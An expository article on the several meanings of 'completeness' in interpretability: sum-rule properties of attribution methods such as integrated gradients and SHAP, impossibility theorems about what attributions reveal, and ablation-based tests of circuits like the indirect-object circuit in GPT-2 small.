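# What "completeness" means in attribution methods and in circuit explanations of neural networks

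## Explaining an output by the inputs and by the network's parts

An explanation of a neural network is complete if it leaves out nothing relevant to the output or behaviour in question. Researchers have defined completeness exactly in several ways, and an explanation can be complete by one published definition and incomplete by another. Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the inputs, and an attribution is complete if the credits add up to the right total. A circuit is the set of parts of a network responsible for some behaviour, and researchers test its completeness by switching parts of the network off and measuring how the output changes.

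Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied language models that pick up a labelling rule from the prompt. Each prompt lists sentences with arbitrary labels, say complaints followed by "bar" and compliments followed by "foo", and ends with a new sentence for the model to label. They measured the margin, which is the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm) means that the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one. They split the margin into a contribution from every internal part of the model, and the contributions added up to the model's own margin with an average error below 0.05 nats, so the split is complete by the arithmetical definition. They also named a circuit of 79 parts, left it running at the last position of the prompt, and replaced the output of the other parts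 of the same kind with output from a different prompt. The margin fell from 1.14 nats to 0.67 with rare words as labels, and from 0.55 to 0.27 with symbols, so the circuit leaves out a good deal by the experimental definition.

A model of this type computes its final scores by adding up the outputs of its parts, so the contributions must sum to those scores whichever parts are responsible for the behavior being explained. Gao and Gao call the sum an accounting identity and do not count it as evidence for their circuit.

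A single paper can use the word in both senses. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "completeness" to mean that their attribution method conserves the total credit from layer to layer. They also use it for the share of a behaviour that remains when they switch the circuit off, which is 0 for a perfect circuit. The method conserves credit however many neurons they then select for the circuit, but they have to measure the score again for each selection. The two kinds of completeness can differ even in a very small network. If either of two parts is sufficient for an output, as in an OR gate, switching one off changes nothing, yet an attribution may well give it half the credit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts the contents of real circuits into AND, OR and ADDER gates.

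### The network as a function and as a graph

A trained network computes a function from numbers to scores. An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each label. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and returns a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. A fixed formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and rescaling the results to add up to one.

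Internally, the same network is a graph of connected parts. The language models discussed here are transformers, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives the usual description of one. A running total called the residual stream starts with the embeddings and passes through the whole model. Attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately, read from the stream and add their results back to it. Because these results stay in the running total, a late part can read what a much earlier part wrote. The graph has an edge between two parts wherever the later one can read what the earlier one wrote.

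Each node of the graph is a component, meaning any part of the network that the researcher chooses to treat as one unit. This choice greatly affects the size of the graph. The models that Li and Subramani examined have between 234 and 1,188 components when the components are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Counting the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks instead gives between 229,376 and 350,208.

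A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of the components, and the edges between them, that researchers think are responsible for one behaviour. The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its proposed circuit for producing the right answer, "Mary", has 26 heads. The circuit is meant to explain the task, which covers a whole family of similar sentences, rather than any single sentence.

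### Which inputs mattered, and which parts did the work

A researcher can ask which words of the sentence mattered to the "Mary" prediction, or which parts of the network contributed to it. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call methods for the first question feature attribution and methods for the second component attribution. They argue that both use the same techniques (perturbation, gradients and linear approximation) and differ mainly in what they apply them to.

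Explaining an output by the inputs and explaining it by the network's parts can give completely different answers. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, requires that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs receive identical attributions, however differently they are built. This is sensible for attribution to inputs but would defeat an explanation by parts, because two networks that compute the same function by different routes ought to get different circuits. The field of mechanistic interpretability took its name partly from this contrast. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the term distinguished work on a model's internals from methods that analysed only inputs and outputs.

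An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input or component, that measure how much each contributed to an output. For a three-word input, the list might be 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, where the negative number means that the third word pushed the output down. Negative contributions can be large. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured contributions to the predicted token in eighteen language models and found that those pushing against it typically totaled seven times the size of the net, which is the sum of all positive and negative contributions. The number of components a prediction rests on therefore depends heavily on which total they are counted against. It is thousands or even hundreds of thousands if that total is the sum of absolute values, but only dozens if it is the net.

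An input's contribution to an output is always measured by comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues start from the way people assign blame, which is to compare an outcome with what would have happened without the cause. A network cannot run on a missing input, so a particular input, called the baseline, has to stand for absence. They suggest a completely black picture for images and an all-zero embedding for text, and they advise checking that the network's score at the baseline is close to zero. Choosing a different baseline changes what the attribution explains.

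### Switching a component off

Components need a stand-in for absence too, and here there is no obvious black picture. To ablate a component is to replace its activation (the numbers it outputs while the network runs) so that it no longer carries information about the current input. Three replacements are common:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero and destroys everything the component writes, including any constant amount that later components rely on.
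- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average over a reference set of inputs, which destroys whatever varies across that set and keeps whatever is constant.
- Resample ablation substitutes the component's activation on some other input, which destroys the information about the current input and puts another input's information in its place.

Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation over zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and gave them noisy results. If a head outputs a name, replacing its output with an average removes information about which name it is but preserves the fact that it is a name. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. In the original sentences one name always occurs twice, so averaging over those would have preserved the useful information that a name was repeated.

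A component's average activation may be one it never produces. Rai and colleagues repeat an example in which a component's activations all lie on a circle and their mean is the centre. The rest of the network may respond to that mean in odd ways. Resampling avoids this by using only activations that actually occur.

Whether a circuit is judged good or bad can depend on what replaces the components outside it. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván describe a group of components whose combined output is constant and nonzero on the task. If the group lies outside the circuit, zero ablation is likely to give the circuit a very bad score and resampling a very good one. Gao and Gao ran into this problem when they replaced the heads outside an earlier, 67-head version of their circuit with averages over ordinary text. The circuit kept none of the margin, but random sets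 of heads did no worse, so the experiment did not distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. Averages over closely matched prompts did distinguish them.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation procedures of seven published studies and found no two alike. The procedures differed in the replacement value, in the token positions affected, and in whether the researchers cut whole components or single edges between them. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit's score reflects these choices as well as the circuit. A circuit's percentage score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation produced it.

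Ablating everything outside the circuit shows whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, while ablating the circuit itself shows whether the model needs it. In Oskin's results for a small model, 53 components arithmetically account for 90 percent of a prediction, but removing 13 is enough to change it, and 8 can produce it with every other component at that position set to zero. Eight random components never produced the prediction in any of the 115 cases tested.

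### Measuring the change in output

On a narrow task, researchers usually measure the effect of an ablation with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on the sentences of Wang and colleagues. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since *e* to the power 3.56 is about 35. For single-token answers, Gao and Gao's margin is the same quantity because the softmax normalization cancels.

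*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) advises against relying on probability to measure the effects of replacing activations. Most of these effects add up in logits, whereas probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides them elsewhere. The logit difference also ignores components that raise both names' logits equally, which is an advantage when studying how the model chooses between the names.

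Language models are trained to minimize cross-entropy loss, which can be measured on any text. For one token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average it over many tokens. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.49, its average for the right name in these sentences, and "Mary" comes next, the loss is 0.71 nats.

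Logit difference and loss can give different results for the same ablation. Suppose an ablation halves the probabilities of both "Mary" and "John" and shifts the lost probability to unrelated words. The logit difference stays the same, but the loss on "Mary" rises from 0.71 to 1.41. An explanation may therefore fully account for the choice between the two names and still miss whatever makes the model predict a name.

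### Sparse autoencoders and what they fail to rebuild

Heads and neurons often play several unrelated roles, so many researchers look for units with more specific roles. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features, using only a few at a time. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that an encoder computes the weights, a decoder reconstructs the activation from them, and training balances accuracy against sparsity. The reconstruction is never exact. If the activation is (3, 4) and the reconstruction is (3, 3), their difference has length 1 and the activation has length 5, so the relative reconstruction error is 20 percent. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this error alongside loss recovered, a score for how much of the model's predictive ability remains when the reconstruction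 replaces the activation.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, build circuits from such features. Their autoencoders failed to reconstruct 1 to 15 percent of the variance of the activations. They keep the unreconstructed part of each activation in the graph as an error node, which has no interpretation but ensures that the features and the error together equal the original activation exactly.

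*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws graphs of this general kind for single prompts, using features that imitate the outputs of the MLP blocks. It reports another "completeness score", which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes as the fraction of each node's input edges, weighted by that node's influence on the output, that come from features or embeddings rather than error nodes. One of the example graphs in *Circuit Tracing* scores 0.80.

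### The properties side by side

Four of the seven properties in the table are called "completeness" in the literature. The other three are closely related, and researchers report them alongside these four. The short names distinguish the properties.

| Property | Who calls it "completeness" | Thing explained | Units | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule: the attributions add up to the output minus the output at the baseline | Sundararajan and colleagues; Arora and colleagues, for a layer-by-layer version | One prediction | Inputs, sometimes components | Arithmetic |
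| Faithfulness: the circuit alone matches the full model | – | A task | Components | Intervention |
| All-subsets test: circuit and model stay close after the same ablation in both, for any part of the circuit | Wang and colleagues | A task | Components | Intervention |
| Removal test: how much of the behaviour survives ablation of the circuit itself | Marks and colleagues; Arora and colleagues | A task | Components | Intervention |
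| Minimality: every component in the circuit matters to the behaviour | – | A task | Components | Intervention |
| Loss recovered: how much of the loss gap between a destroyed and an intact model the explanation closes | – | A task, often as broad as predicting ordinary text | Components, usually learned features | Intervention |
| Graph completeness score: the weighted share of input edges that do not come from error nodes | Ameisen and colleagues | One prediction | Learned features and input tokens | Arithmetic |

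## Completeness as a sum: attributions that add up to the output

The sum rule, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, fixes the total of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. If a model gives a loan applicant a score of 0.8 and the baseline a score of 0.1, the attributions for income, debt and every other input must add up to 0.7.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the gradient is the input's coefficient, and practitioners routinely multiply coefficients by input values to see what contributed to a prediction. Multiplying a deep network's gradients by its input values fails for this purpose wherever the function flattens out.

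Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one input and one ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. The output at x = 2 is 1 higher than at the baseline, x = 0, and only x can have caused the difference. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the gradient method assigns x an attribution of zero.

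Integrated gradients uses the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, not only at the end of the line. The credit for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where F is the network's function and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In words, the credit is the distance that the input travels times its average gradient on the way. In the example the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. The distance is 2, and x gets a credit of 1, which is the whole change in output.

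The sum rule follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the network's output at the fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule, the slope of g is a sum with one term per input:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the integrated gradients, so the two are equal. The proof requires only that the gradient exist at almost every point of the line, so it holds regardless of what the network has learned.

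That condition can fail. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The function has a crease where x₁ = x₂, which holds all along the line from baseline to input. Its partial derivatives therefore don't exist anywhere on the line, so the integrated gradients are undefined. When the inputs can only be 0 or 1, this function is an OR gate, and the example is the case where both inputs are on. A smoothed version gives each input credit of 1/2, by symmetry.

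In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the right value, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise comparing the total with the actual change in output and adding points if the two disagree. In the one-input example, five points give a total of 0.8 and 25 points give 0.96. A correct total shows that the approximation is good, which is useful to know but has little to do with explaining the network.

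Sundararajan and colleagues also make only a modest claim for the rule, calling it a "sanity check" that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". They consider it clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, as in setting an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label. The rule also makes it meaningful to express attributions as percentages of a score. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, they report that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46 percent of one score and all other pairs −3 percent.

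### One property under several names

Several attribution methods have a version of the sum rule, and each tradition names it differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares these versions.

The oldest such attribution method is the Shapley value, introduced in game theory in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Players join one at a time, and each receives the change in payoff when it joins. A player's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders of joining. In any one order, the intermediate payoffs cancel, so the changes add up to the payoff of the full group minus that of the empty group. The Shapley values therefore have the same total, a property game theorists call efficiency.

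SHAP applies the Shapley value to a model's features. In its usual form, it represents an absent feature by averaging the model's output over values of that feature from the data. The baseline is then a distribution of inputs, and the credits add up to the model's output minus its average output. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT instead start from the output and pass credit backward through the network, one layer at a time, keeping the total constant.

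| Name | Method | What adds up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Integrated gradients | Credits of the inputs | Output minus output at the baseline |
| Efficiency | Shapley value | Credits of the players | Payoff of the full group, where the empty group earns zero |
| Local accuracy | SHAP | Credits of the features, plus a constant for the output with every feature absent | Output |
| Conservation | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Credits within each layer | Output |
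| Summation-to-delta | DeepLIFT | Contributions of the inputs | Output minus output at the baseline |

Relevance propagation divides up the output itself, so its total matches that of the other versions only if the output at the baseline is zero. All five versions concern the total over all inputs. A stricter condition, sensitivity-n, applies the same arithmetic to subsets of n inputs.

### Sensitivity, linearity and implementation invariance

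The sum rule on its own is a weak condition. A method that always attributed the entire change in output to the first input would satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore combine it with other properties, which they call axioms.

Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get nonzero credit. The plain gradient violates this in the one-input example. Second, a feature that the function does not depend on must get zero credit. Many papers call this second part the dummy property, and it excludes the method that always credits the first input. Linearity means that if one network's output is a weighted sum of two others' outputs, its credits are the same weighted sum of their credits.

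Implementation invariance is their name for the requirement that networks with identical outputs get identical attributions. They test it on this pair:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks subtract the 1 at different places but give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both output 1, and integrated gradients gives x₁ a credit of 1.5 and x₂ a credit of −0.5 in both. DeepLIFT divides each unit's change from its baseline value among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed. In f, the input to the last ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, with x₁ contributing +3 and x₂ contributing −1. The output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves these contributions to get credits of 1.5 and −0.5. In g, that input rises by 1, with x₁ contributing +2 and x₂ contributing −1, and the credits are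 2 and −1. Both pairs add up to 1, so checking the sum doesn't reveal that DeepLIFT assigns different credits for the same function.

### Paths from the baseline to the input

Integrating the gradient along a smooth path other than the straight line from the baseline to the input gives a different attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues call attributions computed along any such path, straight or not, path methods. They all satisfy the sum rule because, by the chain rule, the slope along any path integrates to the difference in the model's output between its two ends. The choice of the straight line therefore needs a separate justification.

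Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight-line path in two steps. First, they used a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about cost sharing, the problem of dividing a project's cost among its participants, to conclude that only path methods satisfy the sum rule, linearity, the dummy property and implementation invariance together. They then added symmetry, which requires two inputs to get equal credit if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values and equal baselines. They argued that the straight line is the only path with this property.

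Both steps had gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, point out that in Friedman's setting greater demand never lowers the cost and nobody's share is negative. Neither restriction holds for neural networks, whose outputs can fall as an input rises. Here, routes that double back also satisfy the four properties, and some of them give negative credit to an input that never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom that no credit may be negative if the output never decreases on the way from baseline to input. The methods that satisfy all five are the averages over routes that never double back. The Shapley value is one of these, since it averages over all the routes that switch the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual ones.

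The symmetry step fails for a different reason. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recount, Lerma and Lucas constructed paths in 2021 that follow the straight line whenever two inputs match in value and baseline, and wander off otherwise. Symmetry has no bearing on the inputs where they wander. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved four new results, each of which singles out integrated gradients from different assumptions:

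- Among single routes that never double back, it is the only symmetric method whose credits stay the same under a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius.
- Among attribution methods in general, it is the only one that satisfies the sum rule, linearity, the ban on negative credits, independence of units and proportionality. Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the total of the inputs. Credits must then be proportional to the inputs, like the returns of investors who paid into the same fund.
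- It is also the only method that satisfies the sum rule, linearity, the dummy property and a condition on rates. If one model responds to an input at least as strongly as another model responds to some other input, everywhere between baseline and input, then the credit per unit of change must be at least as large.
- For smooth functions, it is the only method that divides a product of powers according to the exponents and carries this division over continuously to functions approximated by sums of such products.

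The second and third results assume the sum rule, and in the first, any path satisfies it. In the fourth, the rule follows from the other assumptions, because shares in proportion to the exponents always add up to the whole. All four sets of assumptions can be disputed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves say that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

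### Equal totals with different credits

The choice of path can change an attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input, where x₁ is always smaller than x₂, so x₁ gets a credit of 1 and x₂ gets 0. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can switch from their baseline values. In either order, only the second switch raises the output, so each input gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of these answers.

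The credits of 1 and 0 match the effect of small changes, since a slight increase in x₁ raises the output and a slight increase in x₂ does nothing. But they are misleading about removal, because setting x₂ back to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, just as setting x₁ back does. The two removal effects add up to 2, while the sum rule requires the credits to total 1, so no attribution that satisfies the rule can report both effects correctly.

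Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a more lopsided example, the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both inputs at 2 and both baselines at 0. The Shapley value divides the output equally between the two inputs, while integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of it to x₁.

Changing the baseline can have the same effect as changing the path. Sarpong and Commey use the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ does not change between baseline and input, so x₂ gets the entire credit of 1. The total is 1 in both cases. Such disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

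### What a user can infer from the credits

People who use attributions usually want to know what would happen if something were different. For example, Liu and colleagues studied the eligibility criteria for clinical trials and took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the overall survival results (cited in Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*).

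This inference can fail. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ − x₁/2, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), so the output is 1/2. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both assign 0 to x₁ and 1/2 to x₂, which satisfies the sum rule. But setting x₁ to zero changes the output from 1/2 to 0, and increasing x₁ slightly raises the output at a rate of 1/2. Integrated gradients assigns zero to x₁ because increasing x₁ lowers the output on the first half of the path from baseline to input and raises it by the same total amount on the second half.

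Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such failures are unavoidable for a wide class of models. In their set-up, a user must decide which of two ways the output behaves, say rising or falling, as one feature increases within a window around its current value. The user sees only the attributions and may apply any decision rule to them, including a randomized one. Specificity is the probability that the user says "rising" when the output is rising, and sensitivity (unrelated to the axiom of that name) is the probability that the user says "falling" when it is falling. Each is the worst case over all models in the class with that behavior.

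The theorem covers every method that satisfies the sum rule and a limited form of linearity: if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the credit that its own function would get alone. Both integrated gradients and SHAP qualify. For any such method and any decision rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a fair coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and one who always says "falling" achieves 0 + 1. The attributions are no better than random guessing in the sense that no way of reading them comes with a better guarantee than ignoring them, unless the user knows something more about the model. This does not mean that half of all conclusions from real attributions are wrong.

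The first assumption is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the window. This is usually true of a black image or an all-zero input, and it is true of a training set if even one example falls outside. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either local behaviour with simple piecewise-linear shapes elsewhere, as ordinary ReLU networks are.

The one-input example from earlier shows how the proof works. Compare three functions with baseline 0 and input 2:

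| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Credit for x | Behaviour near 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rising |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Flat |
| min(x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Falling |

With a single input, the sum rule requires the credit to equal the output's change from the baseline. That change is 1 in all three rows, so nobody can tell from the credit which way the output is heading. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. They keep the function's behaviour inside the window fixed and change it outside, where the baseline lies, to give the credit any value they choose. To handle many features, they use models that depend on only one of them, which linearity reduces to the one-input case.

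They apply the theorem to two tasks. In recourse, someone refused a loan wants to know whether increasing or decreasing a feature would improve their score. In detecting spurious features, a developer wants to know whether the output depends on something it shouldn't, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Both tasks require the user to distinguish between local behaviours that the credits cannot separate.

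Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages, because a worst case is little evidence about typical cases. For the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the attribution and the slope differ in sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved individual features by up to 10 percent of their range, recorded the change in output, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. The plain gradient and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, did much better on some of the tabular data. On images every method was close to guessing, but this is weaker evidence because the experiment treated single pixels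 as features, and people rarely want to know the effect of one pixel.

They recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, a user can vary the feature and watch the output. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and the user wants to detect a change of 1 percent in the output when features move by up to 5 percent. By their formula, five random trials detect a single influential feature with a probability of about 92 percent and never give a false positive. For ten features that may act jointly, they estimate that a probability above 90 percent requires roughly 20,000 trials. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach suits narrow questions about a few features better than open-ended searches.

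### Models and questions that escape the theorem

A defender of integrated gradients can accept the theorem and reply that it concerns a question the method does not address. Integrated gradients divides up the difference in output between an input and a baseline, and in all three rows of the table above, a credit of 1 is the correct division. This reply seems mathematically right to me, but it leaves out much of what people use attributions for, since an applicant refused a loan rarely wants to be compared with an all-zero applicant.

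Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient distinguishes a model that responds to a very small change in its input from one that does not, with specificity and sensitivity both equal to 1. Methods that satisfy the sum rule still fail at this task. In the example that motivated integrated gradients, the gradient of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is zero at x = 2. That is the wrong credit for the output's rise from the baseline, but it correctly indicates that a very small change in x would leave the output unchanged.

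The credits are reliable for some simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues note that most attribution methods recover a linear model correctly. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extend this to additive models, which are sums of functions that each take a single feature and can be very nonlinear. They prove that SHAP, in its usual form, recovers each function exactly, up to a constant, even if the features are correlated. When they trained such a model on travel data and computed SHAP values with standard software, the values matched the model's curve almost exactly.

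Interactions between features cause the trouble. Bordt and von Luxburg show that the Shapley value divides every interaction equally among the features involved, so different functions can have identical credits, and a feature can get zero although it takes part in several interactions. They propose crediting groups of features as well. For x₁x₂ − x₁/2 at (1, 1), the full list is −1/2 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 1 for the pair. It adds up to the same 1/2 as before, but now shows the influence of x₁. However, the list can grow exponentially with the number of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also argues for crediting groups, on the grounds that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attribution fail even when the function is extremely simple.

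Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, generalize the point about simplicity. They start from the set of functions that a user considers possible after seeing the prediction. They call an explanation informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one, where complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. SHAP values are informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. In both cases, the sum rule lets the user find the model's average output by subtracting the credits from the prediction, but for trees of unlimited depth this doesn't make the set of possible functions less complex.

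Günther and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is also uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because a function can have any gradient at one point and behave in any way a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if the user knows that the function's slope and curvature are small. They suggest that developers supplement attributions by disclosing such facts about a model or by vouching for an explanation across a whole region around the input.

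Bilodeau and colleagues relate their theorem to several other negative results. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that, for piecewise-linear models, a method satisfying the sum rule cannot depend on the weights alone. Fokkema and colleagues proved that methods whose credits vary continuously with the input can fail at recourse near a decision boundary, where the right advice switches direction. Han and colleagues proved that for perturbation-based methods there is always some neighbourhood in which the attribution misrepresents the model. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is stronger in one respect, because the failure occurs around the input the user asked about.

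### A different "complete" for rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. A ranking is faithful if it matches the order of the attributions in a given model, stable if it stays the same after retraining, and complete if it orders every pair of features without ties. They warn in a footnote against confusing this kind of completeness with the sum rule.

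To prove this, suppose that income and debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated, so some training runs produce a model that relies more on income and others produce one that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking must rank one above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it must use the same order for every model, which makes it unfaithful to the models that rely more on the lower-ranked feature. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging attributions over many trained models and reporting ties where features are interchangeable, which gives up completeness in their sense.

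They also wrongly say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Sarpong and Commey make a similar mistake when they cite the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, and the theorem limits what users can infer from such methods.

Neither of the two meanings of "complete" implies the other. Suppose a loan score exceeds its baseline by 0.7. Credits of 0.35 for income and 0.35 for the debt ratio satisfy the sum rule but don't rank one feature above the other. Credits of 0.9 for income and 0.1 for the debt ratio rank the features but add up to 1.0 instead of 0.7.

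## Completeness as agreement under every removal: the circuit criteria of Wang et al.

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still leave out components that the model relies on. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem while explaining how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They therefore devised the all-subsets test, in which they ablated the same part of the circuit from both the circuit and the model, compared the two, and repeated this with other parts.

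### The indirect-object circuit

The sentences come from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Each sentence introduces two people, repeats one of the names, and stops where the other name should come next. A simple procedure gives the right answer by finding all the names so far, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. The circuit's 26 heads fall into seven groups, which together roughly carry out this procedure. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.

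| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that record to detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect the repetition directly, by attending from the second "John" to the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
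| Name Mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying of names when the Name Movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found most of these heads by working backward from the output. They replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. They then searched for earlier heads that influence the heads with the largest effects. They call this technique path patching.

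The circuit contains only attention heads, and the MLP blocks kept running in every test, in both the model and the circuit. The task does need the MLP blocks. When all of them after the first were ablated, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Even a perfect score on the all-subsets test would therefore show only that no attention heads were missing.

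### Heads that take over

To check whether they had missed any copies of the three Name Mover heads, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, even though these heads write the answer.

Wang et al. repeated their search on the damaged model and found that other heads were now writing the name to the output. They kept the eight that changed the logit difference by more than 2 percent and did not already belong to another group, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary Name Movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. The Negative Name Movers also pushed against the right answer less strongly, and one began to push toward it.

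Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect again, with zero ablation and a single sentence template. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11 percent. They also added up what each group of heads wrote directly in favour of the right name over the wrong one:

| Heads | Intact model | Name Movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
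| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The eight documented backups made up for 1.1 of the lost 2.5. The other 133 heads, which include the Negative Name Movers, made up for slightly more than that.

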